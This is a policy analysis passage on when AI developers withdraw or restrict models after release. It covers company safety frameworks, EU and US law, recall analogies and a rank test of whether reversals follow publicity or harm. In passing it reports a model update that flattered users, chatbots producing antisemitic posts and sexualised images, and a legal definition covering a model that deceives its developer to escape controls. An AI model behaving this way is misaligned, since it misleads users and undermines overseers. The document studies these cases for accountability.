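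| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What prompts a review after release | A regular risk report | Evidence that safeguards are failing, or a significant change to the product | Monitoring and incidents, or a large gain in ability |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | An unnamed governance function |
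| Is withdrawal required? | No, but a pause is possible | The rules on safeguards don't mention it | No |
| Deadline for withdrawal | None | None in the rules on safeguards | None |

All three companies may also consider their competitors. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release adds little risk if another public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards. Anthropic defended Claude Fable 5 similarly by showing that other models could find the same software vulnerabilities. This reasoning is sound for a single company, but if every developer uses it, they can all cite one another's models to justify keeping their own available.

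### Whether the frameworks governed the reversals

None of the companies appears to have made its main reversals under a safety framework. Some reversals happened before the frameworks existed. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, after the reversals of Tay, Galactica and Replika. Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024, 12 weeks before it published version 1.0 of its framework, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates to 17 May.

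Later cases mostly fell outside the frameworks' scope. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In version 2 of its framework, it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, on the grounds that it did not fit this definition, and said it would study emotional well-being by other means. OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update nine days after the date on that version. The framework therefore gave it no specific reason to test for flattery or to roll the update back. Disputes over an actor's voice or a cartoon character are even further outside its scope.

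Fable 5 came closer to the risks these frameworks cover, because the government feared it could enable serious hacking. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track hacking ability, but Anthropic's thresholds instead cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic suspended the model because of an export-control order, and its own safety policy played no visible part in the decision.

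The frameworks have had more influence before release than after it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might meet its highest threshold for hacking ability. It paused its largest planned training run of that kind while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A security incident at Hugging Face also contributed to the decision. Outsiders doubted that OpenAI had applied its rules in time. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) in July that a model already in use inside the company seemed to meet the criteria for the critical threshold.

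### Withdrawal and recall in the EU

The EU AI Act uses *withdrawal* and *recall* as terms of product law. A withdrawal stops a system in the supply chain from reaching new customers. A recall aims to get the system back from organisations that already have it, take it out of service, or disable it. Deleting a model's download page is a withdrawal, while disabling the copies that businesses have already installed would be a recall. A company can do both for a hosted model by switching it off.

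The Act's strictest duty after release concerns *high-risk* systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". If a national authority finds that a system poses a risk and breaks the rules, it can order one of these steps under Article 79, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, and they usually would not cover a general chatbot.

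General-purpose models, including those behind most chatbots, have separate rules, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can then request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making a request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

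The Commission is not publicly known to have ordered the recall of a general-purpose model. If it ordered the recall of a model with open weights, the developer could delete its own copies, tell known users to stop, and ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove theirs, but it couldn't disable copies on other people's computers. The Act defines a recall by its aim, so a developer might comply by making a serious attempt even if many copies survived. No court has tested this reading.

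Authorities could also act against businesses that had built the weights into their own products. Private users are harder to reach, because a provider recalls a system from its *deployers*, and the Act's definition of that term excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A recall of Microsoft's WizardLM-2 might therefore have removed it from commercial services in Europe but left it on hobbyists' machines.

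The clearest promise to withdraw a model is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. If a signatory finds that a model poses unacceptable *systemic* risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models), it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The company first judges what is acceptable, but the European Commission can challenge that judgement.

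### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

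New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, which has no such ban.

Both are duties to report, so a developer can comply with them by reporting before the deadline, even if it keeps the model online. A report may indirectly lead to a withdrawal by alerting officials who have other powers. Reports create little public pressure in California, however, because the state keeps them confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries.

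California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers injuries or deaths from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition of an incident also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Grok's sexualised pictures would not have qualified, and neither would the suicide of one person after long conversations with a chatbot. California relied on other laws when it ordered xAI to stop producing such pictures, and its separate law on companion chatbots doesn't require withdrawal either.

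SB 53 can make a company's own promises enforceable. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that promised in its framework to pull a model within 24 hours would risk a penalty for keeping it online longer. But the law lets the company choose what to promise, which gives it a reason to keep its commitments vague.

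A promise that appears only in a company's better-known voluntary policy may be harder to enforce, because some companies address the new laws in separate documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit those laws. This is the company's official framework under SB 53 and also the public summary that the EU code requires, while the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its internal work. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

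### What AI could borrow from product recalls

Regulators of cars and medicines have decades of experience with products that turn out to be dangerous after they are sold. The American systems show what AI regulation lacks.

| | Cars | Medicines | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory defect reports | Within five working days of the maker's finding a safety defect | Within 15 days for serious, unexpected side effects | Only for certain serious incidents |
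| Independent investigation | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order a recall | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can inspect factories and records | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models; the US has no equivalent for ordinary faults |
| Public completion rates | NHTSA publishes how many recalled vehicles the makers have repaired | The FDA publishes the status of each recall | None |

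Even these systems don't always compel a recall. Most American drug recalls are formally voluntary, although the government may sue a company that refuses or seize its drugs. The reports and inspections still give the regulator evidence that the company might prefer to withhold.

Such a system can cover software. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million American cars to add safeguards to Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, and sent the fix over the internet. In April 2024, after further crashes, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix had worked. When Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, no regulator made a comparable check, and the public had only the company's one-sentence description of the fix.

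Completion would need a different measure for AI. A company can replace every hosted copy of a model within a day, so the share of copies replaced would soon reach 100% even if the fault remained. A better measure would be the share of test requests that still produce the fault. Reuters measured something close to this when its reporters tested Grok twice in January. A regulator could run larger tests on a schedule and publish the results. For open weights, it could also count how many commercial services had switched to the corrected version.

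The main objection is that AI faults are harder to define and reproduce than brake faults. A picture of a racially mixed group can be right for one request and absurd for another, and people disagree about when warmth becomes flattery. A model can also answer the same question differently each time. If a fault appears in 1 in 1,000 conversations, an investigator who runs 100 independent tests has about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999^100), and needs roughly 3,000 tests for a 95% chance. By then, the company may have changed the model or its system prompt.

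Reports of harm can be useful even when the cause is uncertain, as they are with medicines. Many side effects are rare, and doctors often can't tell whether a drug caused a particular illness. Drug companies must report serious cases even without proof of cause, and the FDA looks for patterns across many reports. An AI regulator could do the same with reports of self-harm or sexualised pictures of real people, where the harm is easier to recognise than the technical fault behind it.

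The objection is stronger against a rule that forces a company to withdraw a model whenever a fault appears. Every large model has faults, so regulators would have to decide which faults were serious enough to require withdrawal, perhaps by setting a maximum error rate for a particular kind of harm. They would also need the exact version of the model, its system prompt and some record of the conversations. Keeping that record conflicts with the zero-retention agreements that many business customers want.

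## Whether reversals follow publicity or severity of harm

Laws and safety frameworks rarely force a company to withdraw an AI product, so the company usually decides for itself. Two hypotheses could explain its decision. Under the *publicity hypothesis*, companies act when many people notice and discuss a fault. Under the *severity hypothesis*, they act when a fault does serious harm, whether or not the public has noticed.

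Both hypotheses predict a fast reversal when a fault is serious and notorious. They disagree about two other kinds of fault:

| Fault | Publicity hypothesis | Severity hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Widely seen but mild | Fast reversal | Slow reversal, or none |
| Serious but little known | Slow reversal, or none | Fast reversal |

Three more cases help to test them. All involve AI output that appeared inside a product people already trusted for facts.

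### Apple's news summaries

Apple introduced AI summaries of iPhone notifications in October 2024, according to SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*. The feature condensed several alerts from one app into a single line and showed it next to that app's logo. On 21 November, a journalist posted a screenshot of a summary that reduced a New York Times story about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested". In December, a summary of BBC alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself, and the BBC complained to Apple.

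Apple did not reply until January, when it promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Publishers and press groups thought this inadequate, and a columnist reported another error in a summary of Washington Post stories. Apple then suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Willison (2024) wrote about the BBC's complaint on 14 December and noted the planned suspension on 16 January 2025. The suspension therefore came about 33 days after the BBC's complaint, or 56 days after the first screenshot.

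Part of the delay may have been technical. Willison understood that the summaries came from a small model on the phone itself, and Apple removed them through a new version of its operating system. But technical constraints don't explain why Apple took weeks to answer the BBC.

The summaries returned on 22 July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, after 187 days. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that Apple now italicized them, labelled them as AI summaries and let users choose which kinds of app to include. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, had wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline, which no developer can yet guarantee for a language model.

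### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are AI-written answers that Google places above its search results. They reached American users on 14 May 2024, and reports of absurd answers began within days, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The answers included advice to eat a rock a day and to add glue to pizza sauce.

Google traced one wrong answer in AI Overviews to a satirical article and others to jokes on discussion forums. It made more than a dozen technical changes, such as limiting the use of satire and of posts by ordinary users, but kept the feature running. Google said that fewer than 1 in 7 million queries with an Overview had produced a content policy violation. That figure covers harmful or obscene material, so it doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong.

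Google may have started cutting back AI Overviews before the public mocked them. Android Authority's *Evidence suggests Google scaled back AI Overview search results* (2024) relays data from BrightEdge, a marketing firm that tracks search results. The share of tracked queries with an Overview fell from 27% to 11% within days of the launch, before the bad answers became notorious. Search Engine Land reports that BrightEdge's figure fell again in June, to 7%.

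If that timing is right, Google restricted the feature before the problem became widely known, presumably because of its own monitoring. But the evidence is weak. *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* (Roytburg, 2024) reports that a Google spokesperson said BrightEdge's queries were not a representative sample. Google did not publish its own figures, and it may have reduced the feature for reasons unrelated to errors. The cutback probably didn't last. Fortune (2025) reports that the Pew Research Center found AI summaries on 18% of the searches it studied in March 2025, although Pew used a different sample.

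### The Google Earth image generator

On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth. Users could zoom in on any place, type a description and get a realistic picture based on Google's satellite and aerial imagery. Journalists and investigators immediately saw the danger, because they use Google Earth to check whether pictures are genuine.

Henk van Ess, a researcher who works with publicly available sources, asked Google's AI satellite image tool for pictures of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza. He told NPR that the tool refused nothing (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). NPR's reporters used it to make pictures of a burning Iranian island and a flooded US Capitol. ETV Bharat's *Google Rolls Back AI Feature That Generated Fake Satellite Images In Seconds* (2026)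 reports that, according to a volunteer group that verifies war footage, people were already using the tool to fake military positions and relabel buildings as schools.

Google first defended the feature, pointing out that every picture carried an invisible watermark. A day after the launch, it withdrew the feature while it worked on "stronger guardrails". Google called this suspension a rollback, gave no return date, and did not specify which pictures had broken its rules, according to Reuters' *Alphabet rolls back AI image generation in Google Earth over policy violations* (2026).

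*Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) compares the Google Earth tool with Meta's Instagram photo feature. Stan writes that the Instagram feature lasted a week, but it lasted about three days.

### The cases compared

A fair comparison has to rate publicity as it was before the first restriction, because a reversal itself attracts publicity, as the suspension of Fable 5 did.

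| Rating | Visibility before the restriction | Severity of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Known mainly to the company, officials or specialists | Embarrassment, offence or errors, with no documented injury |
| Medium | Discussed in the news or a professional community, though few people saw the fault itself | Abuse of a group, misuse of someone's identity or data, or a credible risk to health or public information |
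| High | Examples spread widely among the general public | Sexual abuse, serious injury or death, documented or credibly alleged |

A question mark in the next table shows an uncertain entry. "None known" in the absence column means that no return is known.

| Case | Trigger | Response time | Absence | Visibility | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tay, 2016 | Abusive posts | Under 16 hours | None known | Medium? | Medium |
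| Galactica demo, 2022 | Criticism from scientists | About 2 days | None known | Medium | Low |
| Replika role-play, 2023 | Italian order | 1 day after the order | 49 days, older accounts only | Medium? | Medium? |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italian order | 11 days after the data leak? | 28 days | Medium | Medium |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | Viral pictures | About 1 day | 188 days, for the first users | High | Low |
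| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Missed safety test | No public complaint | None known | Low | Low |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Absurd answers | Possibly before the mockery? | Partial cutback | High | Medium? |
| Sky voice, 2024 | Actor's complaint and public comparisons | 6 days | None known | High | Low? |
| Apple's news summaries, 2024–25 | Complaints from publishers | 33–56 days | 187 days, for testers | Medium | Medium |
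| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Examples of flattery | Up to 2 days | None known for the update | High | Medium? |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | Offensive replies | Under 16 hours | Unknown | High | Medium |
| Gemma in AI Studio, 2025 | Senator's complaint | Hours after her letter, longer after the hearing | None known | Medium | Medium |
| Character.AI chat for minors, 2024–25 | Lawsuits and officials | 13 months to the ban; first limits earlier? | None known | Medium | High |
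| Grok's image edits, 2025–26 | Public and government protest | About 11 days | None known for the blocked edits | High | High |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Government order | No public report beforehand | 19 days | Low | Disputed |
| Muse Image's Instagram feature, 2026 | Protest by performers' groups | 2–3 days | None known | High? | Medium |
| Google Earth images, 2026 | Researchers' tests | About 1 day | None known | Medium | Medium? |

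Character.AI and xAI responded more slowly to the two faults rated high in severity than companies did to most of the others. Google reacted within about a day to Gemini's historically absurd pictures, which had injured nobody. This pattern suggests that reversals follow publicity more than severity, but picking out a few striking cases is a poor test.

### A rank test on six cases

*Kendall's tau* measures how well two rankings agree. It compares every possible pair of cases. A pair is *concordant* if the case that ranks higher on one list also ranks higher on the other, and *discordant* if the order switches:

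tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

The result runs from −1, where one ranking is the reverse of the other, to +1, where they match. Six cases give 15 pairs. In this table, a rank of 1 means the most severe, most visible or fastest.

| Case | Severity | Visibility | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI chat for minors | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Grok's image edits | 2 | 1 | 4 |
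| GPT-4o update | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Muse Image's Instagram feature | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Apple's news summaries | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini's images of people | 6 | 2 | 1 |

Take Gemini and Character.AI as an example pair. Gemini's fault was more visible and Google acted faster, so the pair is concordant for visibility. It is discordant for severity, because Character.AI had the more serious problem and the slower response. Counting all 15 pairs gives:

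- Visibility and speed: (11 − 4) / 15 = +0.47
- Severity and speed: (4 − 11) / 15 = −0.47
- Severity and visibility: (8 − 7) / 15 = +0.07

More visible faults tended to get faster responses, and more severe faults slower ones. But with six cases, a tau of +0.47 or more between visibility and speed would occur by chance about 14% of the time even if the two were unrelated.

The result also depends heavily on one case. Character.AI ranks last for speed because its ban on open-ended chat came 13 months after the first lawsuit. It had already imposed milder limits on teenagers, which count as the first restriction but are harder to date. Suppose those limits came within hours of the lawsuit. Character.AI would move from slowest to fastest, and the results would change:

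- Visibility and speed: (8 − 7) / 15 = +0.07
- Severity and speed: (9 − 6) / 15 = +0.20

Severity would now be the slightly better predictor. Smaller uncertainties about response times have less effect. OpenAI and Meta responded almost equally fast, and swapping their ranks would reverse one pair and change each original tau by 0.13. Measuring Apple's delay from November instead of December would not change either tau, because Apple would still rank fifth.

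The rankings are also matters of judgement. Someone could reasonably consider a false report of a suicide attempt worse than a stranger's picture made from an Instagram account. Anyone who ranks the cases already knows how they ended, and can easily remember a fault as more visible than it was because the company reacted to it.

### Why a list of reversals is misleading

Even a perfect ranking of known cases would leave out most of the evidence. Outsiders usually learn of a reversal because the fault was public. If publicity determines which faults become known, nearly every known reversal will follow publicity, regardless of how the company handles faults that stay private.

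Suppose two companies each have 1,000 faults, of which 200 are severe. At each company, a tenth of the faults become public, regardless of severity, which leaves 900 unpublicized faults, 180 of them severe. Both companies respond to half of their public faults with a reversal. Company A ignores all of its unpublicized faults, while Company B repairs half of its own without announcing it.

| | Company A | Company B |
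| --- | --- | --- |
| Public faults reversed | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Known reversals that followed publicity | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Quiet faults repaired | 0 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| Severe quiet faults left in place | 180 | 90 |

Company B has repaired nine times as many faults quietly as publicly. An outsider who doesn't know about the faults that drew no publicity would see the same 50 reversals at both companies, be unable to tell the two apart, and might conclude that both respond only to publicity.

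The assumption that severe faults are as likely as mild ones to become public is also probably too optimistic. People can easily share a ridiculous picture, but a teenager's private conversations with a chatbot may become known only when the parents read them after the teenager's death.

### What incident databases can add

Databases of AI incidents reduce the problem because they include faults that companies never reversed. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The database's editors had tagged a public response, from a company or another party, for only 48 of them. They began tagging responses in 2023, and 5.8% of new incidents since then have had one.

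A response here means an acknowledgement, such as a blog post. A company may acknowledge a fault without fixing it, or fix it without saying so. The 5.8% therefore shows how rarely anyone can find out from the company whether it fixed a fault, not the share of faults that companies fixed.

Richards and colleagues also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI received fuller responses than individual users did. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew little or no formal response. Every incident in the database had at least one published report, so publicity didn't guarantee a response. But being in the database is much weaker publicity than a week of mockery, and some incidents had only one report while others had 58.

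Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, gathered 9,001 incidents from three databases and compared 1,901 of them with companies' filings to the US financial regulator. Those filings must describe risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Only about 1% led a company to revise its next filing to refer to the specific incident.

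Both studies rely on databases built largely from news reports, so they miss harms that no journalist noticed. Without mandatory defect reports like those for cars and medicines, nobody can calculate what share of unpublicized harms companies ignore.

### Faults that companies fixed quietly or left in place

A few faults have become known in other ways. In January 2026, Google removed AI Overviews for two searches about the normal range of liver tests, after the Guardian found that the summaries gave numbers without accounting for a patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Experts feared that the summaries could lead someone with liver disease to delay treatment. According to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026), Google's clinicians thought the information was not inaccurate in many cases.

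Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that Google removed the summaries for the particular phrases the Guardian had flagged, not for health searches in general. Slightly reworded questions could still bring up an AI summary, according to International Business Times UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. This fits well with the hypothesis that reversals follow publicity, unless the summaries for the reworded questions were better than the ones Google removed.

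The GPT-4o case is stronger evidence that publicity matters, because the company and the type of fault stayed the same while the fault became more visible. Despite private warnings, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter users, then reversed it after a weekend of public mockery. The public examples also added information about how common the flattery was, so publicity was not the only thing that changed.

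### Rival explanations

Speed may depend less on publicity itself than on something that tends to accompany it, such as how easy the feature is to remove. Google could switch off the Google Earth tool without affecting the maps, and Meta could remove one Muse Image feature and keep the rest. Apple's slower response also fits if its summaries ran on users' phones, which would have made them harder to remove. But ease of removal can't explain xAI's delay, since the company could have switched off Grok's image editing.

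Legal exposure does not consistently predict reversals. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. They argue that when a harm falls on everyone, no single victim can hold the company to account. By that reasoning, Google had little incentive to withdraw the Google Earth tool, whose main danger was to public information, but it did so in a day. Character.AI faced a lawsuit and took far longer to impose its ban.

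Several of the faster cases had a named complainant, such as Scarlett Johansson or Senator Marsha Blackburn. A complainant whom journalists will quote can prolong news coverage and tell the company exactly what would satisfy them. This is hard to separate from the effect of publicity. A prominent complainant was also not enough to get a quick response from Apple, which took weeks to answer the BBC.

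The revenue at stake explains some of the differences between Google's decisions. Google suspended Gemini's images of people and the Google Earth tool within about a day, yet it kept AI Overviews running through equally widespread ridicule. Search is Google's central business, and Fortune reports that the company had declared an internal "code red" over competition from chatbots. Withdrawing the Google Earth tool costs far less. However, Google could also repair AI Overviews one type of query at a time, so ease of repair could also explain the choice.

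Clarity of proof may be the best rival explanation for how fast companies act. Anyone could see the fault in a picture of a 1943 German soldier or a fake crater in Gaza. It is harder to establish whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide, and a company can dispute it for years. Clear proof also spreads well, so more visible faults would be reversed faster even if managers cared only about the evidence. But xAI was slow to act on the pictures from Grok, even though they were clear proof.

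Six ranked cases are too few to distinguish between seven explanations, especially when several of the proposed causes usually occur together. A better test would compare pairs of faults at the same company that differ in only one respect, as the private and public warnings about GPT-4o nearly did.

### The strongest counterexamples

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had skipped a test, which shows that a company can act without publicity. Nobody had reported any harm, so the case doesn't support the severity hypothesis either. Microsoft was following an internal rule, and such rules may produce many reversals that outsiders never hear about.

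Fable 5 also went offline before the public knew of a problem. The possible harm was serious and the warning was private, which fits the severity hypothesis. But the US government decided to take the model offline after Anthropic had chosen to keep it online.

Grok's image edits are the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that reversals follow publicity. Few AI faults have been more visible, yet xAI took about 11 days to impose a partial limit. Publicity may even have reduced the pressure to act for a while, since X was reporting record engagement, and companies have less reason to fear a scandal that brings in users than one that drives them away.

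### Publicity as a way of detecting harm

Responding to publicity can be responsible. Users find faults that pre-release tests miss, and they have a reason to share them. Google made this argument about AI Overviews, writing that "there's nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature". A company that ignored public complaints until it had its own proof of harm would often act too late.

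The Google Earth case shows this working well. Researchers published their tests within hours of the launch and explained who could misuse the tool and how, so Google could act before a fake satellite picture misled a government. The complaints were public, but they also contained good evidence of how severe the harm could be.

Some evidence suggests that making failures public improves safety more generally. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite an audit that published how much the accuracy of commercial AI systems differed between groups of people. The providers later narrowed those gaps. In both cases, someone measured the failures systematically before publishing them, whereas social media users choose the examples most likely to get a reaction.

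Publicity can also raise false alarms. Google said many of the AI Overviews screenshots were fake, including some that appeared to show dangerous advice about depression and smoking during pregnancy. A company can manage false alarms by checking such claims against its own records. Missed harms are harder to deal with, because a company that waits for complaints has nothing to check when users are too young, too ill or too attached to the chatbot to complain.
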